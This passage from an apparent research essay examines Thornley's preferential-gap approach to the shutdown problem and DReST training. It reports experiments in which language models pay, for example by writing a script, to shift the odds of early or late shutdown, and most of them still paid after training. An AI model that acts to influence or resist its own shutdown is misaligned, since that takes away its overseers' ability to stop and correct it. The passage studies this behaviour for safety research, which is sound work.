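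This proof assumes that the agent controls its own choice probabilities. If the agent takes tea on Mondays by mistake, it can't get coffee every time just by deciding to, and paying on Tuesdays may be its best way to get more coffee. Thornley and colleagues say that an agent that randomizes and then pays is like someone who chooses to flip a biased coin and then pays to bias it further. That person could have picked an option directly, but someone who sometimes grabs the wrong cup doesn't have that alternative.

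### What three 90/10 agents would pay

Suppose one agent chooses by softmax at temperature 1 and values coffee 2.20 more than tea. The host gives the agent a tea and offers to swap the tea for a coffee at a price of 0.5 on the same scale. Paying leaves the agent 1.70 better off, so it pays about 85% of the time. If the host instead offers to raise its chance of coffee from 1% to 99% for the same price, it pays about 84% of the time.

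A second agent has a preferential gap between coffee and tea and follows Thornley's principle. It also takes coffee 90% of the time when both drinks are free, but it never pays anything to raise its chance of getting coffee from 1% to 99%.

The principle doesn't apply to a straight swap, because each option leads to only one drink. The gap may be wide enough that this agent has no preference between the tea it holds and a coffee it has to pay for. It might then choose at random again and sometimes pay. To avoid this, it would need a further rule, such as keeping what it has unless the alternative is better.

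| The agent | Free choice | Pays 0.5 to swap tea for coffee | Pays 0.5 to raise the chance of coffee from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax, with coffee worth 2.20 more | 90% coffee | 85% of the time | 84% of the time |
| preferential gap, follows the principle | 90% coffee | sometimes, unless it keeps what it has by default | never |
| exact indifference, with a habit of taking coffee | 90% coffee | never | never |

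All three agents lack a preference by Thornley's definition. But an agent that valued long runs the way the softmax agent values coffee would usually give something up to delay its shutdown. Developers couldn't distinguish it from the other two if they saw only choices that required no such sacrifice.

### Language models that can pay for more time

Cullen and colleagues also trained language models with DReST. An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported almost perfect neutrality for two models. It also reported that training lowered one model's average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30. In October 2026 the researchers announced that position bias had partly driven some of their earlier results.

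An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* repeated the experiments with larger models. Four models reasoned briefly, then chose when to shut down and how well to do a task. DReST training raised their neutrality from at most 0.23 to between 0.65 and 0.88. With eight answers per prompt, a model that chose between two run lengths with equal probability would average only about 0.90. Almost all of the randomness remained when the researchers compared answers to prompts with the same option order. The models also nearly always picked the better piece of work for the run length they chose.

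The researchers then tested whether the models would accept lower scores at each run length to influence shutdown, which they had not been trained on. In one example, a model has to summarise a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, in which case its work will score 3 out of 10, and a 35% chance of a late one, in which case it will score 9. It can take time to write a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, even though the work is worse whether shutdown comes early or late. An agent that never accepts lower scores at each run length to shift probability between run lengths will decline to write the script.

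The table shows how often the models paid after ordinary training and after DReST. In the small-gain test, paying raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points.

| Model | Neutrality after DReST | Main test: ordinary training | Main test: DReST | Small gain: ordinary training | Small gain: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.76 | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
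| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.65 | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

Training the models to choose at random made all four less willing to pay, which gives Thornley's argument some support. But every model still paid most of the time in the main test, so choosing run lengths at random doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse to pay. The model with the highest neutrality, gpt-oss-20b, paid more often than Granite, which had the lowest, though this comparison is rough because the models differed in how often they paid to begin with.

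DReST might also have made every choice noisier, which would push the rate of paying towards 50%. The researchers point out that two models fell below 50% in the small-gain test, which noise alone can't explain. The models also behaved sensibly in other tests. They influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time when this improved their work, and at most 8% of the time when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each run length. Raising the temperature of the untrained Qwen model to 1.6 changed how often it paid by at most about two percentage points, although no temperature they tried made its choices as random as DReST did.

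The models may instead have learned to prefer the mixture itself, since DReST gives the highest reward for an even split. In the legal example, the original chances of 65% and 35% are closer to even than 25% and 75%, so a model that preferred even chances would also have a reason to decline. The researchers could test this by letting a model pay to make the chances more even. A model that preferred the mixture might accept, while one that followed Thornley's principle would refuse.

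### Agents that never choose with certainty

Taken literally, Thornley's definitions imply that a softmax agent has no preferences, even between coffee and dishwater, because it gives every option some chance of being chosen. The view that any mixing shows indifference has the same problem when applied to the Luce rule.

Thornley and colleagues avoid this problem in their grids by not using softmax to turn estimated values into choices. They want the probability of bad actions to fall to zero, and softmax would always keep it above zero. But language models do choose their words by softmax, and the tests above ran at a temperature of 1.

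A defender of the definition can treat almost certain choices as certain. The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* does this in practice. It attributes preferences about run length to untrained models with neutrality scores of up to 0.23, and says that the DReST models, which score at least 0.65, lack such preferences. If a model split its choices the same way on every prompt, a score of 0.23 would mean a split of roughly 96/4, and 0.65 would mean roughly 83/17. A 90/10 split falls between the two. Someone has to pick a cut-off, as with the threshold λ for choosable options, because the definition doesn't provide one.

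### Leaving evaluation out

The definitions also leave out how the agent compares the options. A mentalist, who takes preferences to be mental states, will object that someone who prefers coffee can still sometimes pick up the tea by mistake.

Thornley replies that stochastic choice does suffice for a lack of preference "in the relevant sense", because an agent with a preference would reliably choose what it preferred. That is true only of agents that never choose by mistake. Thornley also argues, without using the word "preference", that random choice between run lengths makes it easier to train the further behaviour that keeps an agent from resisting shutdown.

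The second reply is stronger because experiments can test it. The language-model results partly support it, since training on free choices did reduce paying. But developers still need to do some evaluation, because what an agent will pay depends on why it mixes its choices. The softmax agent, for example, would pay for coffee because it values coffee more.

### The cost of having no preference about run length

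Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this kind of neutrality makes agents perform worse. Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who concludes that they should not pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off not having paid. This person forgets that refusing to pay makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can in a run of any given length, but ignores that it could get a longer run.

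Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An agent that always picks the long run collects 100 coins, while one that picks each run half the time averages 50.5. The loss grows without limit as the long run offers more coins. The good results in the grids don't answer this objection, because agents were scored on the share of coins they collected out of those available in the run length they chose. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

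This drawback is partly deliberate, because an agent that seeks a longer run whenever it offers more coins also has a reason to resist shutdown. In the real world, Cullen and colleagues expect a neutral agent to pursue its goals while treating the chances of each run length as fixed, much as a person might if they were certain they couldn't affect when they would die. It wouldn't choose at random between finishing a job and abandoning it.

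The agent then does worse mainly when extra time is worth a sacrifice. In the legal example, refusing to make that sacrifice lowers the expected score by only 0.4 points, but the loss could be far greater in a task where a long run is much more valuable. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance needs substantial further assumptions and evidence.

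If the theory requires only non-trivial randomness, developers could aim for long runs 90% of the time, and the agent would average about 90 coins instead of the 50.5 it gets with an even split. But its free choices would then look just like those of an agent that prefers long runs and occasionally chooses a short one by mistake, so the developers would have to test what it would give up for more time.
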